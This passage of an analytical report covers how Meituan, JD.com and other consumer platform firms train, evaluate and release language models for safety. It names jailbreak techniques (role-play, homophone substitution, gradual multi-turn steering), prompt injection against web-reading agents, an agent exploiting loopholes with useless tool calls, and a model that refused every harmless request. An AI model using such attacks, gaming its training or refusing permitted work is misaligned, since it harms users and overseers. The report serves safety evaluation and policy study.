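| Soft refuse | What did my neighbor order from the pharmacy? | Explains politely that other people's orders are private |
| Soft refuse with guideline | Which pharmacy will deliver prescription sleeping pills without a prescription? | Declines and suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist |
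| Hard refuse | Write me a fake prescription for sleeping pills. | States briefly that it cannot help |

Meituan collected queries from open text collections, government question-and-answer material, its own business risk reports, and attacks written by language models. The risk reports are the unusual source, because Meituan delivers medicine, alcohol and meals and presumably learns from them how people try to misuse its service, which a general-purpose AI lab would have to guess.

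The query about pills without a prescription illustrates the remaining steps. The steps follow Meituan's order, but the details are invented. Suppose the query comes from a risk report about pharmacies. An automated labeler puts it in the category "restricted medicines", and a human checker confirms the label. The checker also considers the self-harm category but rejects it because the customer has mentioned only insomnia. The policy links restricted medicines to the response type "soft refuse with guideline", so the system drafts an answer that declines the request, suggests asking a pharmacist and recommends a particular brand of tea. A human evaluator removes the brand and approves the rest.

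The query and the approved answer then become a training example. In this procedure the model never sees the policy, so it has to learn from many such pairs how to distinguish a sleep aid from a prescription drug. If the labeler misses a hint of suicidal intent and the checker does not catch the mistake, the model learns to give a suicidal customer advice about insomnia.

### The OpenAI method behind it

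Meituan built its policy on a framework from OpenAI, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to rely less on human labelers, who fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgment. In one experiment, some labelers preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

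The team separated the content policy, which defines unsafe requests, from the behavior policy, which sets the right kind of response to each. A single instruction sheet tends to mix these two decisions. Their example covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with three kinds of response: hard refusal, soft refusal and compliance. It also included harmless borderline requests, such as classifying a hateful text, so that the model would learn to help with them.

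They then broke each ideal response into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given answer. Rules rank the combinations of true and false statements. For the query about sleeping pills, a sympathetic refusal would rank highest, a refusal that scolds the customer lower, and an answer that names a pharmacy lowest.

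To use the rankings in reinforcement learning, the researchers turned them into a number:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is one of the grader's probabilities (or a combination of several), and each w is a weight that sets how much that p counts. The researchers found the weights by generating four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and comparing them in pairs. The penalty for a pair is max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), where R is an answer's total reward. If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the better answer leads by at least one point. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each response type. The chat model is then trained to write answers that get a high total reward.

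Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Team members judged the answers without knowing which version had written them. The version trained only to be helpful avoided disallowed content 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of the harmless requests. Adding safety data labeled by people raised the first figure to 100% but lowered the second to 84.7%. The version trained with the rule-based reward scored 97.3% and 97.0%. In an early run with human labels, the model refused every harmless request in the test set because the data contained too few examples of such refusals receiving a low rating.

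The method depends on a good grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. The method saved human work, since the team labeled just 518 answers by hand.

Meituan's report describes using the first half of this method, sorting queries and responses. The company turns approved answers into training targets. The report does not mention a rule-based reward for safety, though Meituan may use one. The difference could matter because when OpenAI's researchers trained a version on ideal answers without the rule-based reward, it was only moderately safer than the helpful-only model. They scored answers directly during reinforcement learning partly because a dataset can fail to capture everything in the instructions. Meituan's human checks may make up for some of this, but the company has not published a comparison showing how much.

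Much less is known about the safety training of LongCat-2.0. In the model card, Meituan mentions "dedicated post-training" in connection with coding and agentic tasks, but does not describe how the model learned to refuse harmful requests. The company may have reused the LongCat-Flash policy, extended it or replaced it. A policy that sorts single queries would need extending for the newer models, because an agent can do harm late in a task that began with an innocent request. *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (Franzen, 2026) reports that LongCat-2.5 can also inspect screenshots and video, so an image might contain a forbidden request.

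### JD.com's SIA

JD.com has published far more about a much smaller model. *SIA* (Zhai, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a shopping-search model with about 15 billion parameters. JD.com started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that its competitor Alibaba had developed and post-trained. SIA stands for synthesize, inject and align, the three stages of the method.

In the synthesize stage, JD.com's engineers used DeepSeek-R1 to turn product records, reviews and search logs into text such as product descriptions and comparisons. R1 also used real shopping sessions to reconstruct plausible reasoning linking a customer's search to the purchase. For safety, the team chose six sensitive topics: politics, "undesirable values", illegal activity, pornography, religion and "historical nihilism", a Chinese political term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's. R1 wrote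 compliant answers to risky questions, cautious analyses of borderline cases, and jailbreaks paired with refusals. The jailbreaks used more than 20 techniques, including role-play, replacing sensitive words with homophones, and gradually steering the model toward unsafe answers over a long conversation.

In one sample answer, a customer wants to buy a prohibited item. The assistant apologizes, cites platform policy and national law, and asks the customer to follow the community guidelines. OpenAI's rules for a hard refusal call for a brief apology and a statement of inability, so the closing reminder would probably lose points for wordiness under those rules. But a retailer can also use a refusal to state its terms.

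The inject stage adds this material to the model's knowledge through further pretraining. The engineers found neighboring layers with very similar weights and inserted new layers between them. At first, each new layer passes its input along almost unchanged, so the enlarged model behaves much like the old one. Training then changes the new layers quickly, the upper original layers more slowly, and the lower ones barely or not at all. About 60% of the text concerns shopping, and the other 40% is general text meant to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. Training begins with simple, low-risk examples and moves on to harder, riskier ones.

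In the align stage, the team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples: 60% shopping tasks, 20% general instructions and 20% safety. JD.com's security and compliance staff reviewed and edited the first 10,000 safety examples. The engineers also trained another model to write attacks, such as a request to describe a banned item as an ordinary product so that it passes review. They collected 10,000 of these attacks, had their safety-tuned model answer them, and gave the answers to the security staff to correct.

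Letting the model answer first may have helped JD.com. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared two ways of passing a safe teacher's behavior to a student model with 1.7 billion parameters. Having the teacher supervise text the student wrote worked better than training the student on text the teacher wrote, which could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did. The comparison is loose because JD.com used a larger model and had people correct its answers, but the company's second batch of safety data does target its own model's mistakes.

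JD.com then tested the model on JDSec, its own collection of jailbreak prompts in eight risk categories. The results are attack success rates, the percentage of prompts that produced the intended harmful behavior, so lower is better.

| JDSec category | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GPT-4o | SIA-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 34.16 | 30.58 | 28.60 |
| Pornography | 13.16 | 9.32 | 10.48 |
| Prohibited items | 10.85 | 9.97 | 7.81 |
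| Rights infringement | 13.94 | 10.28 | 14.08 |
| Commercial violations | 11.61 | 13.45 | 9.34 |
| Religion | 19.59 | 16.32 | 11.11 |
| Discriminatory speech | 12.04 | 10.63 | 11.61 |
| Historical nihilism | 18.06 | 18.79 | 16.18 |
| Average | 16.68 | 14.92 | 13.65 |

The average attack success rate fell by about three percentage points, or 18% of its starting value. Politics and religion accounted for more than half of the drop. Among the categories closest to shopping, the rates for prohibited items and commercial violations fell clearly, while the rate for rights infringement rose slightly. GPT-4o did better than the finished model on pornography, rights infringement and discriminatory speech. About one attack in seven still worked on the finished model, and more than one in four on political topics.

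The gains suggest that the method works, but Zhai and colleagues give neither the number of prompts nor margins of error, so the small changes may be noise. JD.com also designed both the training attacks and the test. The published results don't include how often the model refuses harmless requests, which was a clear problem with OpenAI's human-labeled version. A search model that refused every question about kitchen knives would still score very well on JDSec.

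The engineers also retrained the model with parts of the method left out. Without any of the safety data, the average attack success rate was 16.20%, close to the starting model's. Ordinary shopping data therefore did not weaken Qwen's refusals on this test, unlike the harmless fine-tuning data that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama. Leaving out only the attack examples gave a rate of 15.30%. Skipping the further pretraining gave 16.01%, which removed most of the improvement and suggests that fine-tuning alone would have achieved little.

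The model's score for answering product questions, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 23.87 to 58.01, and its accuracy in recognizing product attributes rose from 50.65% to 91.72%. Its general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, and it scored 78.45 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 78.69 before. In a month of live trials against an ordinary fine-tuned version of Qwen, the new model's search suggestions raised the click-through rate by 1.339%, and its product titles raised the share of recommendations that led to a purchase by 1.93%. JD.com now uses the model in its search system, as well as to review content and detect fraud.

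### Comparison with published behavior specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents cover harmful requests, as Meituan's and JD.com's policies do. Both documents also explain what the model should do, and why, when instructions from the developer, a business customer and a user conflict.

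When a company publishes its safety rules, users can tell whether a refusal is a policy or a mistake. For example, they can look up whether OpenAI meant ChatGPT to refuse to discuss sleeping pills. They could not tell whether the same refusal from LongCat was Meituan's policy or a labeler's error, because Meituan has published only the number of categories and the names of the response types. JD.com names its categories, but lists six for the synthetic data, nine for the safety fine-tuning and eight for the test, without explaining how the lists relate.

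In their documents, the firms also show more concern with legal and commercial trouble. Meituan draws training queries from business risk reports, and JD.com tests for commercial violations and rights infringement. Political and historical topics are prominent because Chinese content rules require it. These priorities are sensible for a search box. JD.com has an immediate problem if its model helps a customer sell counterfeit shoes, but a 15-billion-parameter model that rewrites product titles has few chances to do anything drastic.

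The biggest difference is in the rules on the model's own conduct. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and should not deceive the people it works for or gain power in unauthorized ways. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar the model from pursuing self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or earning revenue for OpenAI as goals of its own. A similar rule on revenue would bear directly on a shopping assistant whose owner measures success in clicks and purchases.

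Meituan's description of its safety policy includes nothing comparable, and neither do its safety test categories, which are harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy. JD.com's named categories do not cover it either. The closest item is hallucination, which Meituan includes under misinformation. Meituan also trained LongCat-Flash to decline to answer when a long document lacks the necessary information. That reduces false statements made in error, whereas deception means misleading someone on purpose.

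There is less evidence from other consumer platform firms. *RedOne 2.0* describes how Xiaohongshu adapted a model to social networks, where slang and norms change quickly. The first training stage aims to establish "initial alignment" and expose systematic weaknesses, but alignment here seems to mean fitting the model to the platform's tasks rather than preventing it from deceiving people. The omissions in Meituan's and JD.com's documents are not evidence of what Tencent or Kuaishou do.

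A published rule is also weak evidence of how a model behaves, and METR still had doubts about misalignment despite Anthropic's detailed specification. JD.com discloses some details that the two specifications omit, including the proportion of each part of its training data and the effect of leaving that part out.

Some of the training most relevant to LongCat's conduct is described outside the safety paragraph. To teach LongCat-Flash to use tools, Meituan's engineers generated practice tasks with simulated customers who dislike being disturbed and volunteer little information. The model had to ask as few questions as possible, and a checklist tracked how much of each task it had completed. This makes the assistant pleasant to use for ordering noodles, but it could teach the wrong habit for purchases that the customer cannot cancel. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, agents should take particular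 care with side effects that are hard to reverse. Meituan's apps may ask for confirmation before any payment, but a developer who downloads the weights has to build that step separately.

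## What the firms test before release

Consumer platform firms mostly publish content-safety results, if they publish safety results at all. Content-safety tests check whether a model answers harmful or forbidden requests. Agent-safety tests check what a model does when it can act, for example by buying goods or running commands on a computer. Developers can also run dangerous-capability evaluations like those in the frontier labs' system cards. Results from any of these tests are more credible if an outside group produced them.

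### LongCat-Flash's safety scores

Meituan gives safety scores for LongCat-Flash (higher is better) in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*. The company built a private set of test queries in four categories, and people checked that each query was sound and in the right category. "Harmful" covers violence, harassment, self-harm and adult content, and "Criminal" covers illegal activity and terrorism. "Misinformation" includes hallucination and unsafe practices, and "Privacy" includes infringement of other people's rights.

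| Model | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 83.98 | 91.24 | 81.72 | 93.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.79 | 87.83 | 83.17 | 98.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.82 | 89.13 | 77.76 | 98.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.56 | 87.58 | 54.91 | 100.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.19 | 81.58 | 45.49 | 98.80 |
| Kimi-K2 | 53.91 | 77.19 | 42.68 | 96.39 |

LongCat-Flash led in the Harmful and Criminal categories, came second to DeepSeek on Misinformation, and was last on Privacy. Meituan praises the model's Harmful and Criminal results but does not mention its last place on Privacy, even though the company holds millions of home addresses.

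The Privacy result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the test may have been small. Meituan doesn't say how many queries it used, but all six scores match a whole number of successes out of 83. If it used 83 queries, LongCat-Flash failed five, Kimi-K2 three, Claude none and the other models one each. Differences that small could be due to chance. The result would be stronger evidence if Meituan used several times as many queries.

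Nobody outside Meituan can repeat the test, because the company has not published the queries. It also has not said how many were jailbreaks and how many were plain requests. It explains how it graded the mathematics, coding and tool-use tests, but not how it graded the safety answers, or whether a person or a model graded them. Keeping the queries private is reasonable, since published test questions end up in other models' training data. Meituan could still publish a few dozen samples and the grading rules, or give the whole set to an outside evaluator.

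The results also depend on the policy used to grade the answers. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on answers that its staff had approved under the company's own content policy. If, as seems likely, it graded the test by the same policy, LongCat-Flash had an advantage over Claude, which was trained under a different one.

Safety policies differ enough to change test results. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' safety, counts only severe violations as unsafe, so a neutral explanation of a conspiracy theory passes but an answer promoting the theory fails. A platform that wants its assistant to avoid such subjects would fail both. The paper's policy also treats denying a past violent event as unsafe, while JD.com's policy rules out challenges to the Communist Party's version of history. An accurate answer about political violence in China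 could therefore be acceptable under the paper's policy but violate JD.com's.

The scores only partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek and Qwen, which must follow the same Chinese content rules as LongCat, scored close to it on Harmful and Misinformation, and the two American models scored far lower. But Kimi-K2, which is also Chinese, came last in both. So some of the differences probably reflect how carefully each developer trained its model to refuse.

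Scores for broad categories can also hide where a model fails. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested several models with reworded, adversarial questions in Chinese and sorted the unsafe answers by topic. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 32.11% of the questions on sexual and vulgar content, and Kimi-K2.5 did so for 32.73% of those on religious and cult-related content. The paper warns that a single overall rate can conceal such weak spots. Meituan's policy has more than 40 categories, but the company published only four scores, so a reader can't tell whether the failures under Harmful were mostly about insults or suicide.

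LongCat-Flash fell short on about one in six Harmful queries, so its safety training was incomplete by Meituan's own standard. The scores are poor evidence that the model was safer than Claude.

### The LongCat-2.0 model card

Meituan published less about safety for LongCat-2.0, released ten months later. The model card lists ten benchmark scores, all for ability, and no safety results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LongCat-2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
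|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software repairs in several programming languages | 77.3 | 84.8 |
| FORTE | General agent tasks | 73.2 | 77.2 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 79.9 | 84.3 |
| RWSearch | Web search | 78.8 | 77.3 |
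| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| Writing Bench | Writing | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 88.9 | 92.4 |

Meituan took Opus 4.8's scores on Terminal-Bench, BrowseComp and the two SWE-bench tests from Anthropic's own reports, and measured the rest itself. Opus led on all four of those tests, while LongCat-2.0 was ahead on three of the six that Meituan ran. A model's score can depend on the software around it and on how the tester sets it up, so this difference doesn't mean that Meituan cheated, but it makes the rows with scores from both companies harder to interpret.

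A technical report would normally give a fuller account. Rama Adi Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, a review for the software company eesel, found that Meituan had published only a launch post as of August 4. Meituan had not answered someone who asked publicly in early July whether a paper was coming. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), published that August, covers the design of one component and tests it on LongCat-Flash and a smaller relative. Meituan may have run its private safety queries on LongCat-2.0 without publishing the results, or it may not have run them.

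The model probably did go through another kind of trial, in which the public used it under a different name. According to Nugraha, an anonymous model called Owl Alpha was free to use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, from about late April until the day Meituan announced LongCat-2.0. One user who ran the two side by side reported the same response time and the same dialogue. Meituan has never confirmed the connection, but in an example in its documentation the model calls itself "OWL". A company can learn from two months of free public use where its model fails on real coding work. But this is a poor way to look for dangerous abilities, because the people who might misuse them already have access.

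Meituan tells developers in the LongCat-2.0 card that the model has not been "comprehensively evaluated for every possible downstream application" and makes them responsible for complying with the law. The same text appears in the card for Meituan's *LongCat-Video*, a video generator with 13.6 billion parameters, where it still refers to the known limits of "large language models". Meituan evidently copied the paragraph from one card to another, so it is weak evidence of how the company tested either model. The video card gives scores for picture quality, movement and how well a clip matches the request, but none for the obvious risks of a video generator, such as sexual images of real people or fake news footage.

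Meituan's newer work on agents follows a similar pattern. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search the web and write a long report together. Agents that read web pages can encounter prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack them, for example by telling them to send the user's files to a stranger. Meituan tested the system on three public benchmarks and one of its own. The public ones grade the finished report on qualities such as coverage and readability, so a hijacked agent could still do well on them.

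Meituan changed its training for LongCat-2.5, launched in November, in a way that bears on safety. 杨亮 (2026) reports in *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* that the company used controls on the training environment and supervision by another language model to stop the agent from exploiting loopholes, such as by making useless tool calls. 杨亮 gives no figure for how often the model still does this after training, which matters to anyone trusting it with a long task. For the launch, Meituan compared the model with American rivals on nine benchmarks covering coding, general and visual agent tasks, according to 快科技 (2026) in *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5*.

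### What other firms publish

Naver published more about content safety in its 2024 report on HyperCLOVA X than Meituan did for LongCat-2.0. Naver's team measured how often the models produced toxic text, tested them for social bias in Korean and English, and had people judge the safety of their answers. Some of these tests use public datasets, so outsiders can repeat those on any Naver model they can access.

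Tencent's 2024 report on Hunyuan-Large and Xiaohongshu's 2025 report on dots.llm1 focus on ability, giving scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Kuaishou's 2025 report on Keye-VL, a model that interprets images and short videos, also focuses on ability. One task in Kuaishou's own benchmark is to recognize pornographic comments under videos. This measures how useful the model is to a moderator, but a model that does it well might still write such comments on request.

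ByteDance has published a test of shopping agents that includes safety. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from other developers on questions with a hidden product hazard.

The table shows what each document reports. "None reported" describes the document, and the firm may have run such tests privately.

| Firm and document | Content safety | Dangerous capabilities | Agent safety | Outside tests |
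|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan, *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | Yes, private queries | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 card | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| JD.com, SIA paper | Yes, JDSec | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Naver, HyperCLOVA X report | Yes, partly on public data | None reported | None reported | None reported |
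| Tencent, Hunyuan-Large report | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Xiaohongshu, dots.llm1 report | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Kuaishou, Keye-VL report | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| ByteDance, Tou and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Yes, on other developers' models | None reported |

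The Naver, Tencent, Xiaohongshu and Kuaishou documents all predate LongCat-2.0, and later publications from those firms could change their rows. Naver's report also predates its safety framework. The empty column for dangerous capabilities is less surprising for the 2024 reports than for LongCat-2.0, because models were much weaker then.

Some of Meituan's ability tests come close to testing agent safety. On τ²-Bench, a model plays a customer service agent who must follow a company's rules while simulated customers ask for refunds and changes. Meituan's LongCat-Flash completed 71.27% of the retail tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 80.00%. A failure might mean that the model gave a refund it should have denied or denied one it should have given, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

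Meituan also built VitaBench, a test based on its own delivery and local services business. The tasks offer more than 30 tools on average, and the models Meituan tested needed over 60 rounds of interaction. LongCat-Flash scored highest, at 24.30, failing about three tasks in four. Meituan deliberately left out long sets of company rules, so the benchmark tests an agent's ability to complete tasks much more than its ability to follow rules.

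### ShoppingComp, a safety test for shopping

Most safety tests assume that the user wants something harmful, whereas ShoppingComp, by Tou and colleagues, covers products that can endanger customers who mean no harm. It mentions metal containers, which must not go into an oven running in microwave mode, and skincare products that irritate the skin when people use them wrongly. An assistant that recommends a popular steel dish to someone with a combination oven could cause a fire without breaking any content rule.

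The benchmark has 145 questions covering 558 scenarios, the situations a product has to suit, such as filming with one hand or in poor light. The team generated 55 questions from the specifications of real products and had people check them. Experts wrote another 42, as well as the remaining 48, which are safety questions. In all, 35 experts worked more than 1,000 hours and 15 annotators worked more than 3,000. The models search the open web for products on sale, whereas most earlier shopping tests used a fixed catalog.

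Each safety question comes with one "trap rubric", a statement of what a safe answer has to do. For the oven question, it might require the assistant to warn that metal cannot be used in microwave mode. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to Google Search, reads the answer and gives it 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Partial credit is impossible, so a well-researched comparison of eight steel dishes with no warning gets 0. The safety score is the average:

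safety pass rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₄₈) / 48

Each v is the score for one question, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 17 of the 48 questions over five runs, or 35.42%. GPT-5 scored 36.67%, Gemini 3 Pro 28.33% and GPT-4o 12.50%. ChatGPT's deep research product, which searches far more of the web before answering, scored only 37.86%. The human experts scored 77.08%, and the annotators, who had less specialist knowledge, scored 60.41%.

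More searching helped the models find products but hardly helped them notice hazards. A plausible explanation is that the customer never asks about the danger, so a model that researches only the stated requirements doesn't look for it. The results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.2's standard deviation was 6.18 percentage points, or about three questions, so the same request might produce a warning in one run but not in another.

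The experts chose risky situations on purpose, and the team left out of the benchmark easy questions that most of the models it was testing had answered correctly, so these figures do not mean that a shopping assistant misses two thirds of the hazards it meets. The grader is also imperfect, and agreed with people on 94.5% of individual judgments about reports. When the team rescored the separate product-matching test with three different graders, the models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5's score ranged from 36.60% to 49.56%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

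An assistant could pass many of ShoppingComp's traps by attaching warnings to everything, and customers would soon stop reading them. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,013 cases about everyday dangers, of which 1,070 are unsafe and 943 are safe. On a safe case, an answer counts as wrong if the model refuses or adds a needless warning. A shopping firm could add safe cases too, for example by pairing the question about a combination oven with one about an ordinary oven, where a steel dish is fine.

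Tou and colleagues did not include a ByteDance model in their results, so ByteDance's customers cannot learn anything from the paper about the assistant they use.

### Whether narrower testing is proportionate

A consumer platform firm can argue that it does not need a frontier lab's tests because its models are specialized or less capable. This is plainly right for some models. JD.com's SIA rewrites product titles and suggests searches, so paying virologists to test it would waste money. 秦 reported that Meituan's chief executive said the company's models will support its main business. A firm can also argue that its release adds little risk if a similar model is already available. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about the same size as LongCat-2.0 and has the same permissive license, so by this argument someone looking for a dangerous open model already had one.

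Proportionate testing of a specialized model covers the harms that model could cause. A video generator needs a test for fake footage of real people, for example, but not a virology test. A retailer that only copied a frontier lab's tests would miss the hazards its customers are most likely to meet, since the labs' own models do badly on ShoppingComp.

LongCat-2.0 is harder to defend in this way, because Meituan built it for coding and autonomous agents and made it available to everyone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 70.8, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.7 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9. An agent that can install software, read error messages and keep trying commands until something works has much of what an intruder needs. Terminal-Bench does not test whether a model can hack, but a score this close to the leaders' is a reason to test for that directly.

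Frontier labs had also run dangerous-capability evaluations on models weaker than LongCat-2.0. Anthropic's May 2025 system card reports them for the Claude 4 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet. When Meituan compared Sonnet with LongCat-Flash, Sonnet scored 70.71 on GPQA-diamond. LongCat-2.0 later scored 88.9. Meituan had switched off Sonnet's extended reasoning, which exaggerates the difference, but there is little doubt that LongCat-2.0 is stronger.

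A decision based on the gap to the frontier also goes out of date quickly. LongCat-2.5 scored 88.4 on Terminal-Bench, just behind Claude Opus 5, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026), a short item based on a report in The Decoder. If both figures come from the same version of the test, Meituan gained 17.6 points in about four months, cutting its share of failed tasks from 29% to 12% and scoring well above the Anthropic model it had trailed in June. Anthropic's score also rose by at least 9.5 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the company has released stronger models since. Meituan was still behind in November, but its model was more capable than any it had used for comparison in June.

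On some tasks it was no longer behind. 快科技 reports that LongCat-2.5 scored 51.8 on AutomationBench, a test of automated tasks, against 50.3 for Opus 5, and that it also ranked first on BrowseComp, at 91.9. It still trailed the American models slightly in coding and command-line work. Meituan again chose the benchmarks, but a company that advertises such results can't easily argue that its model is too weak to need testing.

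The argument about what a release adds has some force. Misusing LongCat-2.0 also required powerful hardware. The smallest verified setup that Nugraha found used eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which rules out most amateurs but not a criminal group that rents them. Yet if every developer can use the last open model as an excuse, none of them ever has to test. The comparison with closed models is even weaker, because Anthropic can monitor how people use Opus 4.8 and close accounts, and an attacker might well prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors.

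Low capability can be a sound reason to consider a model safe. METR found it the most persuasive part of Anthropic's argument for safety. But Anthropic had measured the relevant abilities and let outsiders question the results. The LongCat-2.0 card contains no such measurements.

A first score would not cost much to get. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which researchers released in 2024, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and anyone who can run a model can test it on them. If the model scored high, the firm would need experts and realistic trials before publishing the weights, because the score alone would not show that the model is dangerous. Knowing facts about a virus is far from growing one. A company that trained a model on 50,000 processors can afford the experts and trials too, and ByteDance's 4,000 hours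 of work on shopping questions show that a consumer platform firm can organize them.

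## How the models are released

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in three stages between April and July 2026. It kept the model on its own servers during the first two stages, so it could still fix or withdraw the model. In the third, it published the weights and gave up that option.

### From preview to open weights

Meituan opened a preview version for testing on April 24, according to unnamed industry sources cited in GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026). A software vendor's blog post, remio's *Meituan's LongCat AI Just Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model on Chinese Chips*, describes an invited beta in which each developer could use 10 million tokens every two hours. That is several million words, so the quota probably protected Meituan's servers more than it limited misuse. On May 29 Meituan told users of its older models to apply for the preview,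 according to Tabbit's *LongCat Official Change Log* (2026), a secondhand summary of the company's log.

On June 30 Meituan announced the finished model and began charging for its use. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported that the company had "open-sourced" it that day. But on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Meituan at first said only that the weights were "coming soon". Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) dates their release to July 6.

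| Stage | Who could use the model | What Meituan could observe | What Meituan could limit or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, April 24 | Developers it admitted to its platform | Their prompts, the model's answers, complaints | Accounts, quotas, the model itself |
| Hosted release, June 30 | Anyone using its chat site or paid API | The same, from many more people | Accounts, prices, filters, the model itself |
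| Open weights, July 6 | Anyone with the hardware | Download counts and public comments, plus traffic on its own servers | Its own hosted copy only |

The table shows what a host can technically do, but Meituan's privacy terms may restrict how it uses customers' prompts. A company can learn from this kind of access. TechNode reported that, for LongCat-2.5, Meituan created repeatable training tasks from failures that real agents had encountered, though it is unclear whether those were customers' agents.

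Meituan released LongCat-2.5 in the same order, but the time from preview to open weights fell from 73 days to 45. It offered a preview through its API on September 25, according to TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026), and launched the finished model on November 2. It published the weights on November 9, Franzen reported. For both models, the finished version was available for only about a week before Meituan published the weights. A week is enough to find a broken feature, but it is very short for outsiders to run a serious dangerous-capability evaluation and for the company to act on the result.

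### Why Meituan cannot recall the weights

Meituan has already used its control over the models it hosts. From March 12, 2026, it automatically sent requests for an older reasoning model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking, to a newer version, according to Tabbit (2026). Developers got the new model without changing their code. On May 29, Meituan retired both versions and four other models. It could remove a model from its service in the same way if it found a dangerous flaw.

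Meituan cannot withdraw model weights that other people have already downloaded. It could delete its Hugging Face page, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. The MIT license has no clause for withdrawing permission, and anyone who already has the files may keep sharing them.

Meituan can publish a corrected version of a model, but it can't make anyone install it. Repairing a model's behavior usually means more training, so a developer who has fine-tuned the old weights can't just replace one faulty part. They have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version and test it again. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep using the old version.

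By July 7, a day after the release, a third party called pipenetwork had made an altered copy, *LongCat-2.0-2bit*. It stores each weight in an average of 2.5 bits, which shrinks the model from about 1,600 gigabytes in its 8-bit form to 477. pipenetwork also removed the layers that speed up writing by predicting several tokens ahead. The copy is still too big in practice for a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Its page gives instructions for running it but no test results, so users cannot tell from the page whether compression weakened the model's refusals.

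Another account, bh890, offers a model called ARX with a copy of Meituan's model card, including the LongCat team's email address. The account does not explain whether it changed the weights. A user who found a serious flaw in ARX might well report it to Meituan, which has no control over ARX's files.

### The "Usage Considerations"

Meituan ends the LongCat-2.0 card with a section called "Usage Considerations". In it, Meituan asks developers to consider the known limits of language models, but names only one, that performance varies between languages. It asks them to assess the model only for "sensitive or high-risk scenarios", which it does not define, so a company building a coding agent could reasonably think the request does not apply to it. Meituan also passes legal responsibility to developers and users, including for data protection, privacy and content safety.

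These are requests, because Meituan adds that nothing in the card restricts the MIT license. The license lets anyone use, change and sell the model, which the developer provides without warranty. A company that skipped the safety assessment would not breach the license. Meituan also states that the license grants no rights to its trademarks or patents.

Some of this transfer of responsibility is reasonable, because a developer who downloads LongCat-2.0 can know whether it will be used to write party invitations or to advise patients, while Meituan cannot. But developers need information about the model to take on that responsibility. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary standard from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends giving them a model's intended uses, its limits, steps to reduce risks and advice on safe development. As a minimum, it also expects companies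 to disclose how they tested the model, what they found and which gaps remain. These recommendations appear even in its guidance for narrow, low-risk open models. LongCat-2.0 is a general-purpose agent, yet its model card says little about limits and includes no safety results.

### What a downstream developer can test

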